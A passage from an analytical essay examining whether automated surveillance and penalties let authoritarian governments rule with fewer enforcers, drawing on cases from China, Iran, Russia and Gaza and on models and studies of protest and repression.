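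Anastasopoulos and Lian expect the dilemma to produce "threshold whiplash" in China. Officials tighten controls around politically sensitive moments, the controls catch more people and provoke a backlash, and the central government then abruptly loosens the controls and uses propaganda to repair the damage. Their example is the zero-covid policy, which local officials enforced rigidly for nearly three years. The government largely dropped it on 7 December 2022, soon after protests in November.

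The example fits the theory only loosely. Lockdowns confined whole districts at once, so the harm didn't come mainly from a score that wrongly marked individuals, and the government was also under economic and administrative strain. Anastasopoulos and Lian also cite China's national register, where large internet platforms have had to file details of their recommendation algorithms since 2022. The register shows that the state supervises how companies set up their software, but it doesn't show how the police set up theirs.

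### When a ruler can live with false positives

One reply to the dilemma is that some governments don't mind punishing innocent people. Human Rights Watch quotes Xinjiang documents saying that people "who ought to be taken, should be taken", and it cites credible estimates of up to one million people in the camps. A government that wants to subdue a whole population may find false positives useful, because they frighten people whom no rule has flagged yet.

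People can still have reason to obey when many of the flags are wrong, because each person cares about his own chance of being flagged. At the middle threshold, that chance is 1 per cent for a harmless person and 90 per cent for an organiser, so staying out of politics is still much safer. This protection weakens if the software keeps making new mistakes. With an independent 1 per cent chance every month, about 11 per cent of harmless people would be flagged at least once within a year.

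Backlash is more damaging to a government when its mistakes affect people it depends on. The Xinjiang Party Committee seems to have understood this. In its Bulletin No. 14, it complained that public officials and university students were "difficult to handle", and it gave them gentler treatment than villagers. Officials cleared by the checks could settle matters with their employers and sign a guarantee, and students were to receive "criticism and education guidance" unless the checks found a problem.

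It also matters whether the victims have sympathisers among the people who run the state. The camps in Xinjiang targeted minorities in a much larger country, which could send police and money from outside the region. Zero covid confined people in the big cities, including the families of officials and police, and the government gave it up. A small group that used Xinjiang's methods on a whole country would have to recruit its enforcers from the population it was watching, so many of the people it wrongly flagged would be the enforcers' relatives.

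## Penalties applied by machine

Automated enforcement, the third link of the argument, can cover any of three stages: detecting a breach, deciding on the penalty and carrying it out. The last stage matters most to a ruler who wants to depend on fewer people, because that is when police and soldiers can refuse. In Xinjiang, people still carried out this stage, with officials detaining those whose names the software had produced.

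### China's court blacklist

China's best-known automated penalty began as a way to collect debts. In 2013 the Supreme People's Court opened a national list of people who were able to obey a court judgment but refused to, usually one ordering them to pay a debt. A creditor tells the court that the debtor hasn't paid, and the court decides whether to list the debtor. Airline and railway booking systems then check each buyer's identity number against the list and block listed people from buying plane tickets or seats on the fastest trains. This check doesn't require a clerk or AI.

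By the end of 2018, these systems had blocked about 17.5 million attempts to buy plane tickets and 5.5 million attempts to buy high-speed train tickets, according to China's National Public Credit Information Centre. These figures include repeated attempts by the same person, so the number of people affected was much smaller. The Financial Times reported in December 2023 that about 8.5 million people were on the list.

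A listed debtor can still take a slow train, and can get off the list by paying. But courts also hear cases with a political side. In 2017 the investigative journalist Liu Hu found he couldn't buy a plane ticket because a court had decided he hadn't properly complied with a defamation judgment against him.

China has no single "social credit score" that every citizen carries, though many accounts treat this blacklist as part of one. Sania and colleagues come close to this when they describe the Social Credit System as collecting data for "behavioral scoring". The plan the government published in 2014 covers many separate records and blacklists, and much of it deals with companies. Some cities have tried points schemes for residents. In Rongcheng, for example, everyone started with 1,000 points. Sesame Credit, which many foreign reports confused with the state's system, is a commercial score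 run by an affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba.

If penalties depended on a single score, an official could shut someone out of everything it controls by changing one number. With separate lists, the official needs grounds for adding the person to each one. But Chinese agencies have agreed to act on some of one another's lists, so one court's decision can lead to penalties from several agencies.

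### The red codes in Zhengzhou

In April 2022, several rural banks in Henan province stopped letting customers withdraw their money. Depositors began travelling to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to protest. At the time, people in China needed a green health code on their phones to use public transport or enter most public places, and a red one meant quarantine. Luo (2022) reported that depositors who had left home with green codes saw them turn red when they scanned in at Zhengzhou's main station.

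China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal* reports that Feng Xianbin, who ran the social governance department of the city's epidemic command centre, decided with his deputy, Zhang Linlin, to give depositors red codes. They had two other officials and a manager at the city's data company carry out the decision. Red codes went to 1,317 depositors, 446 of them after scanning a code in Henan and 871 while they were outside the province.

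Five people had therefore restricted the movements of 1,317, or about 263 each, without finding out which train any of them was on. But the five relied on a large existing workforce. Thornton, in *Grid Meets Web*, explains that neighbourhood workers did much of the policing of health codes, and that local governments could change the rules that set the colours. A worker who turned away someone with a red code had every reason to think he was stopping an infection, and if he didn't know he was suppressing a protest, he couldn't refuse to do it.

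After an outcry, the city's disciplinary authorities punished all five. Feng lost his party and government posts, and Zhang received a serious warning and a demotion. The manager and another official each received a demerit, and the remaining official received a serious demerit. Legal experts quoted in Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga* said the punishments left open who was liable for the invasion of privacy. The following month, Sixth Tone reported that depositors' codes were still turning red.

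The codes also failed to keep everyone away. In July several thousand depositors gathered outside the Zhengzhou branch of the central bank. The software had reduced the size of the crowd, but the authorities used physical force against the people who came. According to Thornton, police and men in white shirts beat many of them, and dozens went to hospital.

### Text messages about headscarves

Iranian law requires women to cover their hair in public. In September 2022 the morality police arrested Mahsa Amini, 22, over her headscarf, and she died in custody. Mass protests followed, and many women stopped wearing the scarf. The government has since shifted part of its enforcement from officers on the street to people's phones.

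The UN Human Rights Council's *Consolidated findings of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2026) describes the methods, though Iran has never allowed the mission into the country. One is Nazer, a police app that state-vetted people use to report women without headscarves. According to the Irish Examiner's *Iran electronically scans women for headscarf violations, UN report warns*, the user enters the time, the place and the car's number plate, and the app flags the car to the police. It also immediately texts the registered owner a warning that the police will impound the car if the owner ignores the message. A person therefore detects the violation, while the software identifies the owner and sends the warning.

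Machines also do some of the detecting. The mission received credible information that authorities in Isfahan used cameras, contactless card readers and devices that imitate phone masts to identify women. It describes the use of AI to recognise uncovered women only as "reported", so it is unclear how much of the detection is done by software.

In May 2025 the police texted a woman to say that they had identified her without a headscarf for the fifth time. She had 48 hours to arrange through a police website to leave her car for two weeks in a car park they chose, or they would seize it. The text saved the police from having to collect the car, but only if she believed they would otherwise do so.

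The system has mistakenly sent warnings to women who hadn't left home. Other women learned that their fathers or husbands had received messages about them that gave no time, place or evidence. NIAC's *SMS Hijab Policing Escalates in Iran* quotes a friendlier message, which told a car owner that six months without another offence had cleared the record. It also reports that officials wouldn't explain how they had obtained women's phone numbers, and that a grand ayatollah condemned the texts to male relatives as contrary to Islam.

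People still do much of the work of enforcing the dress code. In its 2025 report to the UN Human Rights Council, the mission cites a human rights group's estimate that the government acted against 30,629 women in 2024 and arrested at least 644 of them, or about 2 per cent. Most of those arrests came during a large police operation. Courts also fined women based on photographs from the police. In April 2025 a Tehran official announced 15,000 more cameras for the city. In October another announced 80,000 trained volunteers to enforce the dress code, which suggests that the cameras are not enough on their own.

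The authorities also make businesses enforce mandatory hijab. The Center for Human Rights in Iran's *Iran’s New Tactics to Crush Mandatory Hijab Resistance* (2025) counted at least 50 cafés, shops and other premises that officials closed between late June and early October 2025 for serving uncovered women. Eleven were in the city of Borujerd and only five in Tehran. Officials have to seal a café by hand, but the threat of closure can lead its owner to enforce the rule for them.

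None of this has restored the old rules. The Korea Times' *Iran hesitates to enforce headscarf rules amid war, economic pressures* (2026) describes women sitting in Tehran's outdoor cafés without headscarves in September 2026, while leaders worried that a crackdown would provoke unrest in wartime. A harsher headscarf law still lacked the president's signature in March. Enforcement continues in some places. Karimi and Lister report in *Iranian women defy efforts by hardliners to enforce wearing of hijab* that at least seven cafés and restaurants in Tehran were closed in one day in July 2026 for not enforcing the rule. In May, readers of Iran International wrote that patrols had returned to Isfahan, Rasht and Anzali.

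This is only weak evidence that automated penalties don't work. The government could have impounded far more cars, but it held back because it feared the reaction. Automation makes it easier to punish many people, but it doesn't remove the political risk of doing so.

Iran has used a more complete penalty against its critics. After the war with Israel in June 2025, the authorities cut off the SIM cards of some journalists and human rights defenders, apparently for criticising the government online. According to the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2026), there was no court order, and the victims also lost access to banking, education and other essential services. The authorities needed no guards to enforce the penalty, and the victims had to delete posts or whole profiles, or publish material supporting the government, to get their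 SIM cards back.

### Twenty seconds for a target

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, that the Israeli military's Lavender system rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. At one point it had marked as many as 37,000 people. Sania and colleagues, who draw on his investigation, report a 10 per cent margin of error in identifying people. They add that the system treated changing phones or addresses every few months as suspicious, which is common during a war.

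Analysts reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each target, checking little more than whether the target was a man. At that rate, one analyst could get through the list of 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. If one in ten was wrong, 3,700 people didn't belong on the list. Spending an hour on each name would have taken 22 analysts a year, and an army could easily provide that many. The reported haste therefore seems to come more from the pace of the bombing than from the cost of analysts.

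The military says instead that analysts check whether each target meets the criteria in international law and in its own orders. In 2024 it denied using AI to identify terrorists and called the system a database for comparing intelligence. Abraham's sources were anonymous, and outsiders can't examine the records of the checks. Lavender may no longer be in use, though Sania and colleagues note that nobody has confirmed this.

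Both accounts agree that a person approved the targets, and soldiers still had to carry out the attacks. But an analyst with 20 seconds to decide lacks the knowledge he would need to refuse, even though he has the authority. The worker who turned away a depositor in Zhengzhou was in a similar position. Automation can therefore make refusal rarer even when it doesn't reduce the number of people involved.

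### Why it is easier to refuse a service than to use force

| Case | Who or what detects | Who or what decides | Who or what carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court blacklist | Creditor | Court | Booking system |
| Zhengzhou | Officials, using a list of depositors | Two officials | Software changes the code, and staff turn people away |
| Iran, cars | App users, police and cameras | Police, apparently by counting warnings | Software sends the text, and the owner or the police move the car |
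| Iran, SIM cards | Authorities watching online posts | Authorities, without a court order | Phone network |
| Lavender | Software | Analyst, reportedly in 20 seconds | Soldiers |

In these cases, software completes the last stage on its own only when the penalty is to withhold something. A booking system or phone network already checks a computer record before it serves anyone, so an official only has to change the record. The thousandth refusal takes no more work than the first, and the official can reverse a mistake in minutes.

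An arrest is much harder to automate. Someone has to go to the suspect and cope if he runs, fights back or has friends nearby. Moscow's metro cameras can recognise a protester, but a police officer still has to detain him. Armed drones can kill without a soldier present, but they can't take anyone into custody.

Withholding a service has little effect on people who can do without it. A blacklisted debtor can take the slow train or get a lift. In Iran, the texts to drivers threatened to take away their cars, a threat that doesn't apply to women on foot. The red code depended on everyone having to show a green one, and it lost most of its force when China dropped zero covid. People who expect a penalty will also find substitutes, such as cash kept at home.

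The ruler also depends on these services. Keeping 1,317 depositors off the trains has almost no effect on the economy, but keeping a million workers off them would hurt the ruler much as a strike would. This kind of penalty therefore works better against a few organisers than against a large part of the population.

A penalty becomes harder to escape when many services rely on the same identity. China's rules for a national internet identity took effect on 15 July 2025. A person registers through a government app and receives a number and a digital certificate, which they can use to log in to participating websites. The site can confirm who they are without seeing their name, which the government presents as a privacy protection. About six million people had signed up by May 2025. Critics such as Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, warned that the scheme would let the state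 follow everything a person does online.

The same design could let an official lock someone out of many websites at once. For now the scheme only checks identities. Registration is voluntary, and people can still log in by other means, so cancelling someone's number would have a limited effect. That would change if banks, shops and employers began to require one.

### When every breach brings a penalty

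Legal scholars call it "perfect enforcement" when technology prevents or punishes every breach of a law. In *The Future of the Internet* (2008), the law professor Jonathan Zittrain warned that devices their makers can alter remotely would bring this closer. A television recorder, for example, could delete programmes that a court had ruled against. He argued that the gap between what a law says and how officials apply it is useful because it lets people notice when applying the law would be foolish.

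Automated enforcement removes the link between the size of a penalty and the chance of being caught. Suppose the fine for speeding is $200 and the police catch one speeding driver in 50. Each offence then costs a driver $4 on average. If cameras catch every speeding driver and lawmakers don't reduce the fine, the average cost rises to $200, a 50-fold increase that nobody voted for.

Officers can also make exceptions, for instance for a driver taking a bleeding child to hospital. Programmers can write some exceptions into the software, but they won't think of them all. Even the speed limit itself leaves room for interpretation. In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and colleagues gave 52 programmers the speed record of one car on an hour-long commute and asked them to write software to issue tickets. Some programs issued none, and at least one issued a ticket for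 every reading above the limit. With such software, the programmer decides how strictly to enforce the limit, and that decision applies to every driver. In a later article, *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (2015), Hartzog and colleagues argued that designers should deliberately keep some of the inefficiency of human policing.

One reply is that officers also use their discretion to bully people. In *Discretionless Policing* (2007), the law professor Elizabeth Joh argued that automating traffic enforcement would take away the excuse police use to stop drivers for other reasons, including their race. There is good evidence that race affects these stops. Emma Pierson and colleagues (2020) studied nearly 100 million traffic stops in the United States and found that black drivers made up a smaller share of those stopped after dark, when officers find it harder to see who is driving. In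 Iran, the UN mission documented morality police officers beating women they had arrested, one so badly that she needed medical treatment, so a woman might reasonably prefer a text message to an encounter with an officer.

This debate is mostly about fairness, but the argument about power depends on which discretion the machine removes. A ruler benefits when officials can choose whom to punish, but is restrained when they can refuse to punish the people he names. He would therefore like software to detect every breach and leave him free to choose which offenders to punish. Tokson's American town, where police could arrest almost anyone for speeding or jaywalking, is an example of such wide choice. Punishing every offender would suit a ruler badly, because his generals and relatives would be punished too.

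Very little political enforcement now runs through all three stages without an official. The clearest case is censorship on Chinese chat services, where software can find a banned phrase in a message, apply the rule and block delivery without telling the sender. In the other cases here, officials, courts or analysts still helped decide whom to penalise, though some barely reviewed the cases. Machines have made minor penalties much easier to impose, and cutting off a SIM card can seriously harm someone without detaining them. But if an Iranian driver ignores a text ordering her to give up her car, the police still have to seize it.

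## Whether surveillance prevents protest

A government that can fine individual opponents or cut off their phones may still lose control if enough of them protest together. The fourth link of the argument therefore depends on preventive repression, acting against people before they protest or organise.

### Why one arrest might stop a crowd

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter described how a whole crowd can depend on very few people. In his model, each person has a joining threshold, the number of others who must already be protesting before he joins. (It has nothing to do with the threshold at which software raises a flag.)

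Suppose 100 people each have a threshold for joining a protest, which is the number of others who must already be protesting. The thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts alone, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are protesting. If the police detain the first person that morning, the protest doesn't happen, because each of the other 99 is waiting for someone else to start.

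If police arrest someone with a higher threshold, the crowd grows larger before it stops. Without the person whose threshold is 50, the first 50 people still gather, but the next person needs 51 others and stays home. Arresting one of the 100 people at random would still cut the protest to 49.5 people on average.

This crowd is fragile because the example spaces the thresholds so neatly. If instead two people had each threshold from 0 to 49, any single arrest would leave the other 99 marching. To keep everyone at home, the police would have to arrest both people who are willing to start. Ten random arrests would catch both only about 1 per cent of the time, while police who knew whom to look for would need just two arrests.

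Surveillance can also prevent a protest without any arrests. If fear of the cameras raises everyone's threshold by one, nobody in either crowd is willing to protest first.

### What the police can't see

The police can't look up a person's joining threshold, and people may not know their own. The economist Timur Kuran applied this kind of model to the revolutions in Eastern Europe in a 1991 article. He emphasised preference falsification, publicly stating a political view one doesn't privately hold, usually out of fear. A clerk who applauds the leader may be loyal, or he may be ready to stop once 5,000 other people have stopped.

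The Stasi had 91,015 staff but didn't prevent East Germany's peaceful revolution. Kuran cited a poll of East Germans taken a few months after the Berlin Wall fell. Only 5 per cent said that a year earlier they had expected a peaceful revolution, and 76 per cent said it had taken them completely by surprise.

Software solves part of this problem. It can find people who have protested before, or who have written what they think in a message the state can read. It is much less useful for finding people like the clerk, who probably feigns support in his messages as he does when he applauds. If the state visibly punishes people for what it reads, more people will hide their views in their messages too.

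Large numbers also protect the people who join late. If the police can detain 500 people in an evening, a protester's chance of being caught is one in two in a crowd of 1,000, but one in 200 in a crowd of 100,000. Face recognition weakens this protection because the police can keep making arrests after that night, as long as the government survives the protest. With footage that identified everyone, officers making 50 arrests a day could detain 18,250 people in a year, or about 18 per cent of the larger crowd.

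### When technology helps both sides

Phones and social media also help protesters find one another, so it isn't obvious which side gains from better technology. Dragu and Lupu (2021), in *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, analysed the question as a game between a government and a single opposition group:

1. The government chooses how much effort, r, to put into prevention, and the opposition chooses how much effort, p, to put into organising. Neither sees the other's choice first.
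2. The government stops the group from organising with probability S(r). If it fails, the opposition brings it down with probability G(p). The government therefore falls with probability [1 − S(r)] × G(p).
3. Both kinds of effort are costly, and better technology makes an extra unit of each one cheaper.

An opposition that expects more repression organises less, because its work is more likely to be wasted, while the government represses more if it expects more organising, because it is in greater danger. Dragu and Lupu prove that better technology therefore always leads to more preventive repression and makes the government more likely to stop the opposition early. The overall chance that the government falls can go up or down.

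A simple version shows how. Let S(r) = r and G(p) = p, and let effort r cost ar²/2 and the opposition's effort p cost bp²/2, so that a and b measure how expensive each side's effort is. In equilibrium, when neither side could do better by changing only its own effort, r = 1/(1 + ab) and p = a/(1 + ab). The costs in this table are invented.

| Situation | a | b | Opposition stopped early | Government falls |
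|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive for both | 4 | 4 | 6% | 22% |
| Cheaper for both | 2 | 2 | 20% | 32% |
| Cheap for both | 1 | 1 | 50% | 25% |
| Cheap only for the opposition | 2 | 1 | 33% | 44% |
| Cheap only for the government | 1 | 2 | 33% | 22% |

When both costs fall from 4 to 2, the government is in more danger, even though it stops more opponents early. When they fall again to 1, it becomes safer. A tool that helps only protesters, such as a new messaging app, also leads to more repression. In the table, it raises the government's chance of losing power from 32 to 44 per cent, but when both costs are already low, it can reduce that chance instead. Either way, the government is worse off once the cost of the extra repression is counted, so Dragu and Lupu expect authoritarian governments to block such a tool if they can. Face recognition does little for protesters, so it is closer to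 the case where only the government's cost falls.

The proof assumes that the chance of stopping a group early depends only on the government's effort. If encrypted messages make organisers harder to find, technology also reduces that chance directly, and the conclusion may no longer hold. The model leaves out the harmless people whom software flags and treats the officers who carry out repression as a cost.

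Famous uprisings can be misleading evidence about surveillance. Anyone who studies only the opposition groups that managed to organise will miss the ones the state stopped earlier, and so will underestimate what surveillance can do.

### Face recognition and unrest in China

The most detailed attempt to measure the effect is *AI-tocracy* (2023), which uses data from China. Beraja, Kao and colleagues collected nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, and 9,267 unrest events from 2014 to 2020 from GDELT, a database that software compiles from news reports. They then picked out the contracts with 7,837 Chinese firms that make face recognition technology. Police and other security agencies had signed 28,023 of these contracts.

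They first showed that the police buy this technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (an administrative level between a county and a province) was one standard deviation higher, its police signed 0.2 standard deviations more contracts in the next quarter. A standard deviation measures how much a quantity typically varies. Simply comparing places with and without the software would mislead, because the police buy more of it where people protest more.

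Beraja and colleagues used the weather to get round this problem:

1. They took 18 daily measurements, such as rain, thunder and wind speed. A statistical method selected the combinations that best predicted local unrest, taking account of whether people were protesting elsewhere in China that day.
2. They used these combinations to calculate how much unrest to expect in each prefecture and quarter.
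3. They checked whether the same favourable weather led to less unrest in prefectures whose police had already bought more face recognition.

An increase of one standard deviation in earlier police contracts reduced the effect of the weather on unrest by about a quarter. A similar increase in a combined measure of face recognition and high-resolution cameras reportedly reduced it by about half. Cameras alone didn't suppress unrest.

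Police control what they buy, unlike the weather, so a prefecture that bought more software may also have trained its officers better or jailed more organisers. Some of the checks count against such explanations. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other bodies outside the police had no clear effect, and accounting for police hiring left the result almost unchanged. But the checks can't rule out every other change in policing that came with the contracts.

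The estimate is also imprecise. With all controls included, the reduction is 28 per cent, and the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 2 to 54 per cent. The count includes every police contract with the listed firms, some of which also make hardware, so some of the contracts may have had little to do with facial recognition.

"Unrest" also covers more than protest. The average prefecture had 2.4 events a quarter: 0.6 protests, 0.7 demands and 1.1 threats (of a boycott, for example). A picket of 20 people counts the same as a march of 20,000. The count also misses whatever reporters don't hear about or censors remove. If police who buy face recognition also get better at keeping protests out of the news, the count will fall even if just as many people protest.

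Beraja and colleagues reply that the Chinese authorities haven't generally censored reports of local unrest, that Radio Free Asia's reports gave similar numbers, and that the results look alike for protests, demands and threats. This reply works well for disputes over wages and land, but less well for protests against the Communist Party itself.

A reduction of a quarter would also leave a ruler at substantial risk. Suppose a country has a 5 per cent chance of a mass uprising each year, and surveillance cuts it to 3.75 per cent. The chance of at least one uprising in 20 years falls only from 64 to 53 per cent. The study measured local unrest, so the effect on a national uprising could be larger or smaller.

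Newer work supports the distinction between cameras and the software behind them. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026, used 8.2 million street-view images to locate cameras in China and compared them with 136,330 protests. Cities that had bought face recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. Camera density alone made no reliable difference to the number of protests in a city. In the most heavily watched places, protests were rarer within 200 metres of the cameras, and some may have moved a few streets away.

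The paper covers far more protests than *AI-tocracy* and reaches a similar conclusion about cameras. But its city-level result is a correlation, so it leaves open why some cities bought the software.

### More arrests and less welfare

Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, studied what local governments do with better information. A ruler who can't tell determined opponents from people who are merely discontented has to use public services to keep everyone content. Xu argues that surveillance lets him arrest the determined opponents and spend less on everyone else.

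The evidence comes from the Golden Shield, a police programme that reached some of China's roughly 3,000 counties before others. Its first phase, completed in 2005, linked population databases with identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a blacklisted petitioner booked a ticket to Beijing, the system notified local police, who sent officers to stop him. A later phase added street cameras in about 660 pilot counties between 2008 and 2012.

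Xu compared how spending and arrests changed in counties that got each system early and in those that didn't. Spending on police, prosecutors and courts rose by 3.6 to 11.6 per cent more where the first phase was complete, depending on the method. Police in the camera counties took about 0.095 more political prisoners per county each year, compared with an average of 0.13. This is a large relative increase, but only about 63 extra prisoners a year across all 660 counties. The true number is probably higher, because the data cover only the 4,531 detentions over 12 years for which human rights groups could document a date and place.

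Welfare spending grew more slowly in the counties with the early databases. In the camera counties, there were 2.4 per cent fewer hospital beds and grain output was 4.7 per cent lower than the comparison predicted, though school enrolment hardly changed. Grain output is a questionable measure of a government's generosity, and faster urban growth in the pilot counties could explain part of the difference, although Xu accounted for the size of local industry.

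None of these figures measures protest. More arrests might mean the police caught organisers in time, or that more people were organising. The early system also relied more on databases and identity checks than on AI. By 2017 the camera counties were no longer arresting more people than the others. Xu suggests that the police may have run out of dissidents to arrest, or that dissidents may have learned to hide, but the data can't show which.

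The higher spending also counts against the idea that surveillance saves police labour. But *AI-tocracy* reports that police forces hired fewer people in the year after they bought face recognition, and that a larger share of those they hired were desk staff.

### What people keep to themselves

Most people who decide not to protest are never arrested, so researchers can't use arrests to study their fear. *Surveillance Silences the Informed* describes a survey experiment with 5,025 people in Kazakhstan in November 2023. One group read a reminder that the government could access their online activity, another read that encryption kept their answers confidential, and a third read only the standard instructions. All three groups then answered questions on sensitive subjects, including whether joining protests for political change is justified.

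The reminder reduced the share of people who answered the sensitive questions by about three percentage points. The promise of privacy made no difference. The people who didn't get the reminder lived under the same government, so the experiment measures what a reminder adds to the fear people already have. The effect of surveillance itself could be much larger.

In June 2013 Edward Snowden revealed how much data American intelligence agencies collected. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney (2016) used the revelations as a natural experiment and found that traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell by nearly 30 per cent afterwards. These readers had much less to fear than Kazakh dissidents, and reading an article is much less risky than marching.

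In *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences*, Xu (2023) gave college students in two regions of China different information about surveillance. Reading about either digital surveillance or human watchers made students less willing to take part in politics, but reading about digital surveillance did less damage to their trust in other people.

This difference could matter because human watchers can provoke the protests they are meant to prevent. *Does State Repression Spark Protests?* examines Upper Silesia, in Poland, under communism. An additional secret police officer in a community was associated with a 0.09 standard deviation increase in protest. If cameras frighten people without making them as angry, the record of the old secret police forces may understate how well modern surveillance can prevent protest.

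The fear may also wear off. Chen and Zhan found in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* that new surveillance projects in China made people more compliant at first, but the effect faded as people got used to being watched and learned what they could get away with. Stronger surveillance didn't bring it back. The study looked at everyday compliance, so its findings may not apply to protest, where the penalties are much harsher.

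### The Moscow metro

Moscow police have used face recognition to keep people they already know away from protests. Cameras in the metro compare passengers with a watchlist, and a match alerts officers at the station. OVD-Info, a Russian group that monitors political arrests, had reports of 141 people detained this way by the end of 2022. Police made many of these arrests on or before public holidays, such as Russia Day on 12 June, when they expected demonstrations. They often let people go after a few hours, by which time the day's protest was over.

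The watchlist partly solves the problem of hidden thresholds, because people who have protested before have already shown that they are willing to. It doesn't help with people who have never protested. The 141 detentions were also a very small part of the crackdown, as OVD-Info counted more than 19,000 detentions over anti-war protests in 2022. A new law also threatened people with up to 15 years in prison for spreading "false information" about the army. The cameras alone therefore can't explain the decline of large demonstrations.

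Surveillance footage more often helps the police after a protest than it prevents one. According to Global Voices' *How authoritarian states are building an international market for digital surveillance*, more than 220,000 video devices fed Moscow's central storage system in 2023. Police came to Yevgeny Yesenov's flat the day after a rally in 2021, and he was sentenced to four years in a penal colony.

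Global Voices also describes more recent cases. In June 2026, a 15-year-old girl from the Stavropol region received 70 hours of compulsory labour for writing "Navalny", the name of the late opposition leader, on a bus stop in February. Officers from the police anti-extremism centre had been monitoring the district. A pensioner in Astrakhan, whom police also identified from footage, received three years of restricted freedom for writing "No to War" on buildings in red marker.

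The cameras didn't prevent either act, though the sentences may frighten others. In *Safe City, Silent Opposition*, a study of 180 Russian cities, Martínez Pérez expects surveillance to replace mass gatherings with quick, disruptive acts, and graffiti roughly fits. He also expects a dense enough network to end those acts, but they hadn't ended in Stavropol or Astrakhan.

### Blank paper in China

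In November 2022, China had its most widespread political protests since 1989, despite having hundreds of millions of cameras and a health code on almost every phone. On 13 October, Peng Lifa had hung banners from a bridge in Beijing, calling for an end to lockdowns and the removal of Xi Jinping, and the police took him away. In Granovetter's example, removing the person willing to go first would have been enough to stop the protests. But pictures of the banners spread, and protesters chanted Peng's slogans six weeks later.

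On 24 November a fire in a block of flats in Urumqi killed ten people. Many Chinese people believed that covid barriers had trapped the victims or delayed the fire engines, which officials denied. Crowds protested in Urumqi the next day and then in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities. CNN verified 23 demonstrations in 17 cities. Many protesters held up blank sheets of paper, which contained no banned words for censorship software to detect.

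Lockdowns had affected almost everyone, so many people may have become willing to protest in the same week. A list of known dissidents is of little use when that happens.

Surveillance was more useful to the police once the crowds had gone home. The New York Times reported that a man in Beijing wore a balaclava and goggles to a protest and changed his jacket to evade plain-clothes police. An officer still called him the next day because his phone had been in the area, and three officers then came to his door. In Shanghai, police stopped people in the street, searched their phones for foreign apps, and filled the protest sites with officers and barriers. Beijing police detained several people who had attended a vigil, including the book editor Cao Zhixin, who spent about four months in custody.

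The protesters still got much of what they wanted when the government gave up zero covid in December. Smaller protests have continued. Freedom House's China Dissent Monitor recorded nearly 1,400 in the third quarter of 2025, 45 per cent more than a year earlier. Most of the protests it records are about issues such as unpaid wages, housing and land. Local protest is thus common despite China's surveillance, while movements that spread across cities remain rare. Censorship and the ban on independent organisations could also explain that pattern.

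### Iran since 2022

Iran has had larger protests, and its government has used far more force against them. The demonstrations that followed Mahsa Amini's death in September 2022 lasted for months, and the UN's fact-finding mission found credible figures of as many as 551 deaths. The authorities already had ways to watch protesters' phones. In October 2022 The Intercept reported on leaked documents about a system called SIAM, which can list the phones in an area, track them and slow down their connections. The documents describe what the system can do, but not how often the government used it.

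The next large wave of protests began on 28 December 2025, when shopkeepers in Tehran closed their shops over the collapse of the currency. Within two weeks they had spread to every province. Like the lockdowns in China, the currency crisis hurt people who had never been in trouble with the police.

The government cut off the internet on 8 January, which made it harder for protesters to organise and to send footage abroad. But it also stopped the online messages that software could have searched to identify organisers. A government that could reliably identify organisers from those messages would have had good reason to leave the internet on.

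Iran's Revolutionary Guards, the Basij militia and the police put down the protests, reportedly with help from foreign militias. The government counted 3,117 dead, including members of the security forces, about a tenth of the estimate that Anastasopoulos and Lian cite. Arrests continued for weeks after the streets had emptied. Phone and camera records can help police make such arrests, but it is hard to tell how many depended on them.

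## The officials and police a ruler still needs

Iran's government survived the protests of January 2026 because thousands of armed men were willing to shoot at crowds. If those men had refused, cameras and phone records couldn't have saved it. The critics' central objection to the narrow claim is that a ruler can use software to locate his opponents, but he still needs people to act against them, and those people may refuse or turn against him.

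### Guards who can remove the ruler

A force strong enough to protect a ruler from his people is also strong enough to remove him. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Milan Svolik counted 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 205 of them, and popular uprisings removed 32. The two causes can overlap, though, because officers sometimes act once crowds are in the streets, as Egypt's army did against Hosni Mubarak in 2011.

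Suppose a ruler keeps n thousand soldiers. Each year an uprising has a 40/n per cent chance of toppling him, and his own soldiers have a 0.4n per cent chance of doing so. With 5,000 soldiers, the risks are 8 and 2 per cent, or 10 per cent together. With 20,000, they are 2 and 8 per cent, which is the same total. He is safest with 10,000, when each risk is 4 per cent and the total is 8 per cent.

If surveillance halves the risk of an uprising at every size of army, the ruler's safest number of soldiers falls to about 7,100. The formula is n = √(U/c), where U and c are the two invented numbers, 40 and 0.4. Because of the square root, the safest size for the army falls more slowly than the threat. For 100 soldiers to be the safest number, the ruler would have to make an uprising 10,000 times less likely. Other formulas would give other figures, but *AI-tocracy* estimated that face recognition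 in China reduced unrest by only about a quarter.

In *The Guardianship Dilemma*, R. Blake McMahon and Branislav Slantchev (2015) argued that the usual reasoning exaggerates the danger of a coup. Soldiers who overthrow a ruler must then face the enemy he hired them to fight, so a serious threat can keep them loyal. By the same reasoning, surveillance that pacifies the population could make a coup more tempting, because officers who seized power would face little unrest.

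### Supporters the ruler has to pay

Selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), deals with how a ruler keeps his supporters. The selectorate is everyone who could help choose the ruler. The winning coalition is the smallest group within it whose support keeps him in power. In a dictatorship, the coalition may be a few thousand officers and officials drawn from a much larger party.

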